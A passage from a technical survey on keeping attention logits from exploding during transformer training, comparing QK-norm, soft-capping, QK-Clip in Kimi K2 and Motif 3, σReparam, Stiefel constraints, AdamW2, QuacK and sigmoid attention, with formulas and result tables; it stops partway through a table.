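The released model instead has no gains in its QK-norm. Each head keeps its one length-dependent coefficient, which weight decay pulls towards zero. The training runs were stable with this design, but the coefficient still grew when the team trained number-predicting models in BF16. Its average in the same layer reached about 30 times the value under FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding, and predictions got worse. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* therefore uses FP16 for the first stage of those models. Rounding errors can evidently contribute to growth in any scale left unconstrained,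 much as they did in the query weights of Qiu and Yao's GPT-2 runs.

### The backward pass

QK-norm changes the gradients as well as the logits. If δ is the gradient for a normalised query and s is the root mean square of the original query, then without gains the gradient for the original query is

(1/s) (I − qqᵀ / ‖q‖²) δ

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the part of δ that points along q. Making the query longer would not change the loss, so the gradient never asks for it. The factor 1/s also means that longer queries receive smaller gradients, which weakens any feedback between growing queries and growing keys.

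In *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) tested how much the bracket matters. They kept the normalisation when computing the logits but treated s as a constant during backpropagation, which leaves only δ/s. Some training recipes and tools for interpreting networks do the same with other normalisations. In a language model with 17.65 million weights and no learned scale, this raised the test loss by 0.060, or about 6% in perplexity. The loss rose with all six seeds, and a repeat on different hardware gave the same result.

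The growth of W_Q did not cause the damage, even though its size rose to more than four times its usual value and large weight-matrix norms, spectral or otherwise, are often treated as warning signs. The researchers split the change in the gradient into a part that only rescales W_Q and a remainder that also changes the direction of other tokens' queries, since all tokens share the matrix.

| Part of the change kept | Size of W_Q, relative to normal training | Increase in test loss |
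|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of W_Q only | 3.5 | 0.003, within the margin of error |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 0.074 |
| All of it | 4.2 | 0.058 |

With normalised queries, a matrix several times larger did no measurable harm. This supports the idea that weight growth destabilises attention through the logits, but the evidence comes from a very small model that was not close to diverging.

The experiment may also help explain why gains grow. Throughout training, the gradients indicated that sharper attention across the heads as a whole would have lowered the loss, but QK-norm without a scale prevents this sharpening. When Zhang, Wang and Lin gave each head a learned scale, the heads could sharpen their attention, and the difference in loss between the two kinds of backpropagation shrank to 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero over three seeds. Removing every learned scale would make the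 bound on the logits firm, but it would also prevent the model from sharpening its attention where that would reduce the loss.

### Use in open models

QK-norm has become common in open language models. Tao and colleagues name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as models that use it, and Raschka also lists OLMo 2, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2 uses a per-head variant. Qwen3-Next uses zero-centred gains, which are stored as differences from 1, so weight decay pulls the gains towards 1 instead of zero.

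The popularity of QK-norm is weaker evidence of its benefit than it seems, because developers seldom train a large model twice to test one component. The best comparison Sebastian Raschka could find comes from OLMo 2, where loss spikes became less frequent after the team added QK-norm and moved the other normalisation layers. Because the team made both changes at once, the comparison does not show which one reduced the spikes.

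## Capping logits and rescaling weights after a step

QK-norm changes every query and key, including those in heads whose logits are small. The remedies in this section act mainly on logits or vectors that have already become large. Soft-capping and activation clipping act inside the attention calculation. QK-Clip shrinks the query and key weights after the optimiser's step and leaves the attention calculation unchanged.

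### Soft-capping

Soft-capping replaces each logit z with

f(z) = c · tanh(z / c)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the result always lies between −c and c. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(z / c). With a cap of 50, this gives:

| Logit z | Capped logit | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.87 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 49.9999998 | 0.000000008 |

The cap leaves a logit of 10 almost unchanged. For a logit of 500, it makes the gradient that reaches the query and key through that logit about 120 million times smaller.

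The cap does not limit the queries, the keys or their weights, so the dot product it is applied to can still grow. Once that dot product has reached 500, a change to 400 or 600 barely affects the loss, so there is almost no gradient to reduce it. But all tokens share the same query and key matrices, which still receive full gradients from pairs of tokens with small dot products. If those gradients enlarge the matrices, the large dot products grow too. Muon adds to the problem because its updates stay full-sized even when the gradient is tiny.

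Su observed this in tests, where the logits stayed bounded after the cap but not before it. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on one of its language models, raises the same objection.

Capping also removes most of the difference between large logits. Without a cap, softmax gives practically all the attention to a logit of 600 over one of 500. With a cap of 50, the two differ by only 0.0000002 and get practically equal weight. A cap of 50 also doesn't prevent saturation, because it still allows logits to span a range of 100, and a range of 13.6 can be enough to saturate softmax with 8,192 tokens.

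The cap does limit how much a large logit changes when the weights change. Making a query 1% longer adds 5 to an uncapped logit of 500, but it changes a capped logit by about 0.01 · z · f′(z), which is at most 0.22 when c is 50. This may be why Rybakov and colleagues' model could train at the same learning rate with soft-capping alone as with QK-norm.

However, the cap has no effect when a long key is almost at right angles to a query, because their logit is close to zero. The gradient for the query still grows with the length of the key.

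According to Su, Google used soft-capping in its language model Gemma 2 (2024), trained with Adam, and replaced it with QK-norm in Gemma 3 (2025). Su speculates that Google may have switched because it noticed that the logits were still growing before the cap was applied. Model quality is another possible reason, since QK-norm gave lower perplexity than soft-capping in Rybakov and colleagues' comparison at an ordinary learning rate.

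### Clipping the entries of queries, keys and values

Some earlier open models limited the query, key and value vectors themselves. This kind of clipping sets every entry above a limit c to c and every entry below −c to −c. A query or key with dₕ entries then has a length of at most c√dₕ, so

|z| ≤ √dₕ · c²

If query and key vectors have 128 entries, each clipped to between -8 and 8, no logit can exceed 724. That is more than enough to saturate the softmax but below the thresholds of 1,800 to 10,000 from the divergence experiments. Clipping the value vectors limits the size of attention's output but doesn't affect the logits.

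Unlike gradient clipping and L2 normalisation, clipping entries one at a time can change a vector's direction. A limit of 8 turns (4, 40) into (4, 8), so the second entry is twice the first instead of ten times. Clipped entries also pass back no gradient, so the weights that produce them can keep growing with no gradient from the loss to shrink them, as can happen with soft-capping.

### QK-Clip

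QK-Clip uses the max logit only as a trigger. For each head h, it works as follows:

1. During the forward pass, the attention code records the head's largest logit in the batch, S_max.
2. The optimiser updates all the weights as usual.
3. If S_max is greater than a threshold τ, compute γ = τ / S_max.
4. Multiply the head's query and key matrices by √γ each.

Suppose a head has a maximum logit of 400 and the threshold is 100. Then γ is 100/400 = 0.25, and QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weight matrices by √0.25 = 0.5. Each logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so halving both matrices divides it by four, which lowers the maximum to 100 on the same inputs.

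| | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 400 | 100 |
| Second-largest logit | 396 | 99 |
| Attention on the top token, relative to the second | 98% to 2% | 73% to 27% |

A single clip this large would noticeably change what the head does, since it has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 4. In normal use, the clip acts as soon as a head exceeds the threshold, so the factor stays close to 1. If a head's logits grew by 0.5% per step, each clip would shrink its two matrices by 0.25%. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001 shrinks them by 0.001% per step, so QK-Clip would act like weight decay 250 times stronger, applied only to heads that exceed the threshold.

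Logits can still exceed the threshold after clipping. S_max is computed with the weights from before the update, so if the update raises the largest logit from 400 to 404, the clipped head ends up at 101 instead of 100. A new batch may also contain a pair of tokens with a larger logit. And because S_max is the largest logit, not the largest absolute value, a head with logits between −1,000 and 50 would not be clipped even though its softmax could be saturated.

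Moonshot's first version used the largest logit in a layer to shrink all of that layer's heads by the same factor. Su found that only a few heads per layer had exploding logits, so the method was shrinking the others unnecessarily. If the worst head's logits had to be cut by 1% per step for 1,000 steps, the same cuts would reduce the logits of a head that was not growing to about 1/23,000 of their original size. The team therefore switched to a separate factor for each head.

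### Adapting QK-Clip to multi-head latent attention

Moonshot developed QK-Clip for a model with MLA, before *QK-Normed MLA* showed how to use QK-norm with MLA. QK-Clip changes only the weights, so it adds no computation when the model generates text.

MLA does require one adjustment. Each query and key has a content part and a rotary part, which encodes position, and the logit is the sum of their two dot products:

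z = (q_C · k_C + q_R · k_R) / √dₕ

Each head has its own weights for q_C, k_C and q_R, but all heads share one rotary key, k_R. Shrinking that key would affect every head in the layer. QK-Clip therefore leaves it alone and puts the whole reduction on the rotary query:

| Part | Factor | With S_max = 400 and τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Content query, q_C | √γ | 0.5 |
| Content key, k_C | √γ | 0.5 |
| Rotary query, q_R | γ | 0.25 |
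| Shared rotary key, k_R | 1 | 1 |

If the logit of 400 consisted of 300 from the content part and 100 from the rotary part, these would fall to 75 and 25, which add up to the threshold of 100.

### The Kimi K2 runs

Moonshot combined QK-Clip with Muon, weight decay and a fixed scaling of the updates, and named the result MuonClip. The company developed it after the max logit quickly passed 1,000 in an unclipped Muon run of a mixture-of-experts model with 53 billion weights, 9 billion of them active for each token. *Kimi K2* says that logits this large usually lead to instability, including large loss spikes and occasionally divergence, but does not say that this run diverged.

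Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with a logit threshold of 100 and reports no loss spikes. The published loss curve is unsmoothed and shows every step except those at the very beginning of training.

Su gives the timing:

| Training step | Max logits |
|---|---|
| About 7,000 | The first heads pass 100 |
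| 7,000 to 70,000 | Muon keeps raising the logits of some heads, and QK-Clip keeps reducing them |
| After 70,000 | All heads fall below 100, and clipping stops |
| About 220,000 | End of training |

During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads passed the threshold at least once. The model has 61 layers of 64 heads, so this was about 500 heads, or an average of eight per layer. Clipping had no effect on the remaining two-thirds of the run.

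To check whether clipping harms the model, Moonshot trained two smaller models with 3 billion weights, one with plain Muon and one with MuonClip at a threshold of 30. Their validation losses were almost the same over about 20,000 steps, and ability tests showed no statistically significant decline. Because the threshold was stricter than K2's, these results are reasonable evidence that QK-Clip is harmless in models of this size.

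These experiments provide much less evidence that QK-Clip prevents divergence. The 3-billion-weight model trained well without it. Neither the 53-billion-weight run, whose logits exploded without clipping, nor the Kimi K2 run, which used QK-Clip, had a comparison run. Max logits can also fall without clipping, as they did in Moonlight. Retraining the 53-billion-weight model with QK-Clip and continuing the unclipped run for just as long would show whether clipping prevents divergence.

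### Shared keys in Motif 3

A later large model exposed a weakness in the equal split between queries and keys. *Motif 3* (2026) describes Motif Technologies' 314-billion-weight language model, trained with Muon on about 12.5 trillion tokens. To save memory, its 80 query heads share 16 sets of keys and values, so five query heads use each set.

In preliminary experiments, the usual factor of √γ on both sides shrank the shared keys faster than training could restore them, and their weights drifted towards zero. *Motif 3* attributes this to gradients from the different query heads, which partly cancel when they meet in the shared key. If G heads share a key, the signal that restores it is weaker by a factor of about √G. The team therefore gave the key a smaller share of the reduction:

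r = 1 / (1 + √G), key factor γʳ, query factor γ¹⁻ʳ

With five heads per key, r is 0.31. For the head with a max logit of 400 and a threshold of 100, the content key weights shrink to 0.65 of their size and the content query weights to 0.38, so the product of the two factors is still 0.25. As in Kimi K2, the rotary query is scaled by the full 0.25 and the shared rotary key stays the same.

The uneven split reduces the side effects on other heads but doesn't remove them. When several heads share a key, the head that needs the most clipping sets the key's factor. If one head's logits reach 400 and those of the other four heads stay below 100, the content part of the other four heads' logits still falls by 35%, compared with 50% under an equal split.

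Motif Technologies set the threshold to 100 for most of training and raised it to 200 for a later stage with sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Longer sequences alone hardly require such an increase, because the logit gap that gives one token 99% of the attention rises only from 13.6 at 8,192 tokens to about 17 at 256,000.

The logits are hard to monitor because flash attention does not store them all, and recomputing them would take a lot of compute. But it does keep a running maximum for each query. The Motif team changed the code to combine these into one maximum per head, which added negligible work. They also clipped only every ten steps. Splitting the matrices across many GPUs also makes rescaling harder, because the software must first find each head's weights. Su says this is somewhat harder to implement with Adam than with Muon.

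### Software support and Kimi K3

Other developers can now use QK-Clip without writing their own version. NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.qk_clip*, part of the training library Megatron Core, recommends it for Muon and includes an option that only logs the max logit. SandAI's *Support Muon QK-Clip* describes support in an attention library and calls the method essential for preventing loss spikes and divergence caused by exploding logits. The Kimi K2 experiments do not show that the method is essential, because none compared training with and without clipping at a scale where the logits exploded.

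It is less clear whether Moonshot still uses QK-Clip. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a successor with 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion active for each token. In the launch announcement, Kimi attributes stable training to several changes, including Per-Head Muon, which optimises each attention head independently. The announcement does not mention QK-Clip, but it is only a short summary of the design. K3 also uses a new attention mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, so it may not need clipping as K2 did.

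### QK-Clip in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, whose large logits may be part of how it works. *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) tested QK-Clip on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model whose max logit was already about 4,800. A threshold of 100 would have required cutting the largest logits to about a fiftieth of their size and would have changed about 27 heads that had worked well. Shrinking the weight matrices also would not have reduced those logits as intended, because they come largely from biases.

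The logits did not grow further with AdamW, Muon or a new variant of Muon. The overall maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value, and the norms of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%. Das and colleagues conclude that the model did not need QK-Clip. They still tested it, setting each head's threshold 10% above the largest logit in the first ten steps.

They used self-distillation, in which a model (the student) learns from its own answers. A second copy (the teacher) receives extra information, such as an expert's demonstration, and provides the target predictions. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's and move 1% of the way towards them at each step.

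The new optimiser, Muon-RT, drops Muon's running sum of gradients. Instead, it adds a small contribution from the difference between the teacher's and the student's weights, which records the student's recent updates. The scores below are accuracies on two fine-tuning tasks:

| Optimiser | Tool use | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Muon with its usual running sum | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| The same with QK-Clip | 67.0% | 68.8% |
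| Muon without the running sum | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| The same with QK-Clip | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| Muon-RT | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Muon-RT with QK-Clip on the student | 66.0% | 70.6% |
| Muon-RT with QK-Clip on student and teacher | 67.3% | 70.1% |

QK-Clip lowered Muon-RT's scores on both tasks. On tool use, clipping the student lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 66.0% with the learning rate held fixed. The drop looks larger when measured against the best Muon-RT run, because that run used a different learning rate.

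Das and colleagues traced the damage to the difference between the student's and teacher's weights. When QK-Clip shrinks a head in the student but not in the teacher, Muon-RT treats the resulting difference as learning, and later updates shrink the head further. In one query matrix, shrinking a single head by 10% created a difference equal to 1.9% of the matrix's norm, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% from ordinary learning. The difference took about 225 steps to fall below 0.2%. Clipping the teacher as well removed the mismatch but disturbed the teacher's attention and therefore its predictions.

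The harm to Muon-RT is specific to how it uses the teacher's weights. Plain Muon scored higher with QK-Clip, by about four points on tool use when it kept no running sum. That gain is hard to explain because the logits weren't growing, and chance may account for part of it. Changing the weight of Muon-RT's teacher contribution from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 lowered tool-use accuracy by more than six points, which suggests the scores are very sensitive to small changes. The experiments still show that a threshold suited to training from scratch can be far too low for a model that already has large logits.

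### Does QK-Clip only treat a symptom?

QK-Clip reduces the weights after they have grown but does not remove the source of the growth. For example, it does not change Muon's running sum of gradients, which may still point in the direction that enlarged the logits. This would help explain why some heads in Kimi K2 needed clipping over tens of thousands of steps. *Controlling changes to attention logits* instead limits how fast the logits can change.

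Su accepts much of the objection and compares QK-Clip to an antibiotic, which may not be the most sophisticated treatment but is often among the most direct and effective. Moonshot had already tried less direct methods. Neither lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights nor raising their weight decay worked. Normalising three of the four parts of MLA's queries and keys kept the logits down, but the model did very poorly when the team extended its context. Su suggests clipping wherever instability appears. For instance, if attention outputs exploded, one could shrink the output matrix, although doing so separately for each output dimension would be impractical.

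The objection applies more strongly to soft-capping, which limits the logits passed to softmax while the weights continue to grow. QK-Clip reduces the weights, so it acts one step earlier in the proposed causal chain. How much the remaining cause matters depends on how long it lasts. In Kimi K2, the logits of all heads eventually stayed below the threshold without clipping, which Su attributes to weight decay once training is stable. If the cause of logit growth is strongest early in training, controlling the logits until it weakens may be enough.

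Under stronger pressure, clipping can fail, as it did at ten times the usual learning rate in *QK-Normed MLA*.

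## Limiting how fast query and key weights change

QK-Clip shrinks query and key weights only after a head's logits pass a threshold, while other methods restrain these weights at every step, however small the logits are.

### σReparam

σReparam, the method of Zhai and colleagues, separates the size of a weight matrix from everything else about it. In place of W, the layer uses

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) W

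where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a single learned number that usually starts at 1. Dividing by σ(W) leaves a matrix with a spectral norm of 1, so the spectral norm of Ŵ is γ.

σReparam can still represent any matrix, because γ can take whatever value the matrix needs, but it slows the growth of the spectral norm. In one head of the Merck model, a perfectly aligned AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.0001 raises the spectral norm of an ordinary query matrix by 0.022, because 64 × 768 weights move together. The same step raises γ by only 0.0001. But γ can keep rising throughout training, so σReparam sets no hard limit on the weights or the logits.

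Finding σ(W) exactly at every step would be slow, so Zhai and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. They keep two vectors of length 1, u and v, from one training step to the next and update them once per step:

u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖

σ(W) ≈ uᵀWv

Each multiplication stretches the part of v along the matrix's strongest direction more than the rest, so v gradually turns towards that direction. If the two largest singular values are 10 and 5, one round shrinks the part of v along the second direction by a factor of four relative to the part along the first. The weights change little between training steps, so the estimate can track them. Extra rounds brought no improvement.

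The calculation usually needs 32-bit arithmetic. It did not slow the training steps of a speech model, but it increased the step time of a translation model from 1,700 to 2,200 milliseconds. A trained model needs no extra computation when it runs, because developers can compute Ŵ once and store it.

### Trials of σReparam

Zhai and colleagues trained a ViT-B image classifier at two learning rates and two batch sizes, with and without five epochs of warm-up. The standard model trained only with the default settings and diverged in the other seven combinations. With σReparam in every linear layer, all eight runs converged, and their accuracy averaged 81.4%.

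They also removed the layer normalisation before each attention step, so the token vectors no longer had a fixed length and γ alone could not bound the logits. The improvement therefore came from controlling the weights throughout the network, and the grid doesn't show how much the query and key matrices contributed.

The learned γ was essential for good performance. Fixing it at 1 gives an older method, spectral normalisation, which was stable but reached only 69.8% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for σReparam under a similar recipe. In speech recognition, fixing γ at 1 raised the word error rate on the harder development set from 20.5% to 62.9%. These tests fixed the norm of every linear layer, so fixing only the norms of the query and key weights might harm performance much less.

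The translation experiments are closer to the Merck stress test because they used no gradient clipping. The table shows how many runs out of three diverged or failed to train. DeepNorm rescales skip connections to make very deep post-LN models trainable.

| Layers in encoder and decoder | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
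| 18 each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 each | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Vanishing gradients also contributed to the failures of the deepest post-LN models. The 100-layer DeepNorm models are easier to interpret because their attention entropy collapsed without severe vanishing gradients. σReparam kept these models from diverging without gradient clipping, but it lowered translation quality. The models with σReparam averaged 28.0 BLEU on the test set, while the only DeepNorm run that didn't diverge without it scored 29.2. Ordinary pre-LN models never failed at any depth and scored 28.3 with 100 layers.

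The case for σReparam is weaker in language models. Zhai and colleagues saw no instability in their 32-layer language model without it, and suggested that entropy collapse is less likely when tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Later experiments showed that such models can diverge. In Rybakov and colleagues' language model, σReparam allowed a learning rate of 0.02, half of what QK-norm allowed.

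### Matrices with orthonormal columns

A Stiefel constraint fixes all the singular values of a matrix, whereas σReparam controls only the largest. The Stiefel manifold is the set of matrices with

WᵀW = I

which means that the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Every singular value is then 1.

Yoshihara used a variant of Muon that keeps weight matrices on this manifold. At each step, the optimiser runs 20 rounds of an inner calculation to find an update that preserves, to first order, the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. A finite step still moves the weights slightly off the manifold, so the optimiser then sets all the singular values back to 1.

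The five GPT-2 runs lasted 50,000 steps, with gradients clipped at a norm of 1.

| Attention matrices | Feed-forward matrices | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Unconstrained | 3.386 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.368 |
| Stiefel | Right angles, free column lengths | 3.354 |
| Right angles, free column lengths | Stiefel | Unstable |
| Right angles, free column lengths | Right angles, free column lengths | Unstable |

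Unlike spectral normalisation of the whole network, fixing the norms of the attention matrices did no visible harm here. But the constraint wasn't needed for stability, because the unconstrained run was stable too. That run had a weight decay of 0.1, while the matrices with free column lengths had none. Yoshihara acknowledges that weight decay might have stabilised those matrices. With a single seed, the differences in loss among the stable runs could also be due to chance.

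Yoshihara also proved that the constraint keeps the softmax gradients from vanishing. If no token vector is longer than R, then

|zᵢⱼ| ≤ R² / √dₕ

Each of the N attention weights is then at least exp(−2R² / √dₕ) / N, which puts a positive lower bound on the size of the softmax Jacobian. If column lengths are unconstrained, growing query and key weights can bring the Jacobian arbitrarily close to zero.

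In practice, the guarantee is very weak. In Yoshihara's model, dₕ is 64 and R² is 768 if the layer-normalisation gains are 1, so logits can range from −96 to 96. For 1,024 tokens, the proof guarantees a Jacobian norm of only about 10⁻⁸⁵. The ceiling of 96 on the logits is more useful, but it can rise because AdamW still trains the gains, with no weight decay. Doubling the gains would raise it to 384.

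### Limiting percentage growth

Qi and colleagues leave the size of the weights free and limit how much it can grow in one step. Their optimiser, AdamW2, relies on Weyl's inequality, by which the spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms. If U is AdamW's update before multiplication by the learning rate α, then

‖W − αU‖ ≤ ‖W‖ + α‖U‖

To keep the norm from growing by more than a fraction τ, it is enough that

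α ≤ τ ‖W‖ / ‖U‖

AdamW2 estimates both norms by power iteration and lowers the learning rate for any matrix whose update would otherwise break this rule. For example, if W has norm 2, U has norm 20 and τ is 0.004, the highest permitted rate is 0.0004. AdamW2 would therefore lower a scheduled rate of 0.001 to 0.0004 for that matrix at that step.

Qi and colleagues tested AdamW2 by training models without learning-rate warm-up. Their models crashed without warm-up when trained with ordinary AdamW. The table includes Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image.

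| Model | AdamW with warm-up | AdamW2 without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, accuracy | 80.22% | 80.58% |
| ViT-L, accuracy | 81.65% | 81.82% |
| Swin-S, accuracy | 83.02% | 83.14% |
| Swin-B, accuracy | 83.48% | 83.44% |
| GPT-2 with 125 million weights, loss | 2.848 | 2.840 |

Under AdamW, a vision transformer (ViT) with a billion weights crashed within a few steps without warm-up and had one loss spike with warm-up. Under AdamW2, it trained without a spike. The ViT runs with AdamW2 didn't use gradient clipping, so clipping can't explain their stability. The language models were trained with gradients clipped to a maximum norm of 1.

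The learning rates that AdamW2 actually used rose early in training, much as in a warm-up, but at a different pace in each layer. AdamW2 limited the learning rate most often in the early layers. It therefore seems to work partly as an automatic warm-up for each matrix.

A percentage limit suits models whose weights settle at very different sizes, since a single absolute limit would hardly suit them all. The spectral norm of the query-key product rose to about 16,000 and then levelled off in a vision transformer that trained successfully. It settled at about 60 in a successful GPT-2 run and reached 20,000 in a failed one.

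A percentage limit still lets growth compound. At a τ of 0.004, a matrix can double in 174 steps and become 54 times larger in 1,000. The limit also has no effect on a large enough matrix, because an ordinary step is a small percentage of its size. In a Merck-sized head at a learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW2 would stop limiting even perfectly aligned steps once the norm passed 5.5. At 0.001, the learning rate in the ViT experiments, that threshold would be about 55. AdamW2 is therefore better suited to preventing early jumps than slow growth over a long run.

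### Limiting the change in the logits

An attention logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so a given change to the query weights tends to change the logit more when the key vectors have larger norms. *Controlling changes to attention logits* uses this relationship to set separate learning rates for the query and key weights.

Take a query q = W_Q x and a key k = W_K y. If one optimiser step changes them by Δq and Δk, their dot product changes by

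Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk

Suppose that x and y have length 1 and that updates have a norm of at most D before multiplication by the learning rate. Then Δq is no longer than η_Q D and k is no longer than ‖W_K‖, which bounds the first term:

|Δq · k| ≤ η_Q D ‖W_K‖

In the same way, the second term is at most η_K D ‖W_Q‖. To stop these bounds from growing with the weights, each learning rate has to be inversely proportional to the norm of the other matrix:

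η_Q = a / ‖W_K‖, η_K = a / ‖W_Q‖

The total change in the dot product is then at most

2aD + a²D² / (‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖)

The last term is small unless the weights are close to zero. Dividing by √dₕ gives the change in the logit.

The resulting method, QuacK, applies this rule to each head. It measures norms relative to their values at the start of training, so if the norm of a head's key matrix doubles, the learning rate of its query matrix halves. The proof holds for both the spectral and the Frobenius norm. The main trials used the Frobenius norm, which performed almost as well as the spectral norm in a small model.

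QuacK slows the growth of the logits from quadratic to linear. Suppose both matrices start with a norm of 1 and each ordinary step adds 0.01 to both norms. After 10,000 steps, the product of the norms is about 10,200. If each step instead adds 0.01 divided by the other matrix's norm, the product rises by about 0.02 per step and reaches only about 200, though it can still rise without limit as training continues.

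MLA needs more learning rates because it computes queries and keys with two matrices each, one that compresses the token vector and one that expands the result. The content part of a logit therefore depends on four matrices, and QuacK divides each matrix's learning rate by the product of the other three matrices' norms. All heads share the compressing matrices, so the head with the largest product of norms determines their learning rates. One of these shared matrices also compresses the values, so QuacK can slow changes to the values too, although they don't affect the logits of their own layer.

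### QuacK against QK-norm and QK-Clip

The trials used language models with about a billion weights, trained with Muon in BF16 for 5,000 steps on sequences of 2,048 tokens. They compared QuacK with QK-norm, with QK-Clip at thresholds of 30 and 100, and with a fixed reduction in the learning rate of the query and key weights.

At a base learning rate of 0.0003, all the methods gave similar losses. Raising the rate to 0.003 or 0.03 improved the best results considerably, but the methods then differed in stability. QK-Clip did worse than QuacK at 0.003, especially with MLA, and became unstable at 0.03. The fixed reduction was stable but gave higher losses than QuacK with both standard attention and MLA.

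With standard attention, QuacK performed almost as well as QK-norm. With MLA, *Controlling changes to attention logits* ranks QuacK first among the methods it considers practical, which exclude QK-norm because of its overhead during text generation. *QK-Normed MLA* later removed most of that overhead, which weakens the case for QuacK in models with MLA.

The comparison also tested four values of QuacK's main setting but only two thresholds for QK-Clip, so QuacK was tuned more. All the runs used one dataset and one basic architecture, and 5,000 steps are too few to show whether linear growth eventually causes problems.

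In a simpler test at a high base learning rate of 0.03, lowering the rate for only the query and key weights made training stable, which is good evidence about the cause of the instability. Moonshot had tried the same remedy while developing QK-Clip and found that it didn't work. A lower rate may only postpone logit growth, which would be enough in a run of 5,000 steps but not in a much longer one.

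### Learning rate, warm-up and weight decay

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate of the whole model. This works, but Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models without QK-norm diverge at lower learning rates. The QuacK trials also show that a low learning rate can hurt results, at least in short runs.

A longer warm-up lowered the loss and made it less sensitive to the learning rate, most clearly in larger models. This sensitivity also fell when weight decay did not depend on the peak learning rate, as in the original AdamW.

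Wortsman and colleagues used QK-norm in both experiments, so the results show that warm-up and weight decay help a model whose logits are already under control, but not whether they could control the logits without QK-norm.

µParam is a set of rules for keeping the best learning rate the same as a model gets wider. In tests without QK-norm, the simple version, which only makes learning rates depend on width, did not remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates. The full version also starts the query weights at zero, divides the logits by dₕ instead of √dₕ, and changes the starting weights of the output layer.

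µParam did keep the best learning rate steady. But changing the divisor to dₕ by itself didn't remove the need for QK-norm either. Simple arithmetic suggests why. With 64 entries per head, the new divisor makes the logits eight times smaller, but the query and key matrices only have to grow 2.8-fold each to cancel the difference. With both QK-norm and the full version of µParam, a model trained without diverging even at a learning rate of 1.

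### Weights, changes and logits

The methods differ most in how large the logits can grow over a long run. The upper bounds on logit size below are for one head with the Merck dimensions, whose query and key matrices start with a spectral norm of 1. They assume perfectly aligned AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, no weight decay and layer-normalisation gains of 1. QuacK uses the spectral norm here and starts at the full learning rate.

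| Method | What it limits | Ceiling on logits after 1,000 steps | After the 80,000-step schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 52,000 | Over 260 million |
| AdamW2, τ = 0.004 | Percentage growth of each matrix | 32,000 | Over 260 million |
| QuacK | Change in the logits per step | 4,400 | 320,000 |
| σReparam | Growth of each matrix, through γ | 116 | 6,900 |
| Stiefel constraint | Size of each matrix | 96 | 96 |
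| QK-norm with RMSNorm | The logits, through the gains | 9.7 | 578 |

Only the Stiefel constraint and QK-norm keep the max-logit ceiling below 1,800 for the whole schedule. In the experiments on learning rates and noisy data, configurations diverged above different thresholds, the lowest of which was 1,800.

A method with a high ceiling can still work in practice. AdamW2 prevented crashes even though its ceiling is hardly lower than plain AdamW's, probably because those crashes began with sudden early growth. AdamW2 might be less effective against growth like that in Kimi K2, where the first heads passed a logit of 100 only after about 7,000 steps.

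Limits on weight matrices also don't control logits that come from other parts of the model, such as the learned biases that cause the largest logits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. σReparam, QuacK and the Stiefel constraint would not stop those biases from growing. QK-norm would limit their effect, because it rescales the queries and keys after the model has added the biases.

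## Replacing softmax with bounded attention functions

Softmax divides each exponential by a sum over all tokens, so one token can gain attention only if others lose it. Sigmoid attention drops the shared sum and computes each weight from its own logit:

aᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(zᵢⱼ + b))) = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(zᵢⱼ) + exp(−b))

The bias b is usually the same for every pair of tokens. The second form is the softmax formula with the constant exp(−b) in place of the sum of the other tokens' exponentials.

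Sadashivaiah and colleagues combine earlier theory into an argument that this should make training more stable:

1. Each weight depends on one logit, so raising that logit leaves all the other weights unchanged.
2. The Jacobian from logits to weights is therefore diagonal, whereas softmax's has an entry for every pair of tokens in a row.
3. Each diagonal entry is a(1 − a), which is at most 1/4 however large the logit.

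They also argue that sigmoid attention suits their data. Several regulators can control a gene at once, but with softmax, a model can attend more to one regulator only by attending less to the others.

Ramapuram and colleagues proved that transformers with sigmoid attention, like those with softmax attention, can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Their proof needs four heads per layer, compared with two in the softmax version.

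### The bias of −ln n

Without a bias, sigmoid attention gives a logit of zero a weight of 1/2. If all of a query's logits are zero in a sequence of 8,192 tokens, its weights sum to 4,096 instead of 1. Ramapuram and colleagues recommend a bias of b = −ln n for n tokens, which is about −9.01 here. Each weight then starts at 1/8,193, and the sum starts at about 0.9999.

They also proved that for any row of logits exactly one bias makes the weights sum to 1. If all the logits lie between m and M, that bias lies between −ln(n − 1) − M and −ln(n − 1) − m. A fixed bias of −ln n is therefore right only while the logits are close to zero. For 8,192 independent, normally distributed logits with mean zero, the expected sums are:

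| Standard deviation of the logits | Sum without bias | Sum with b = −ln n | Softmax |
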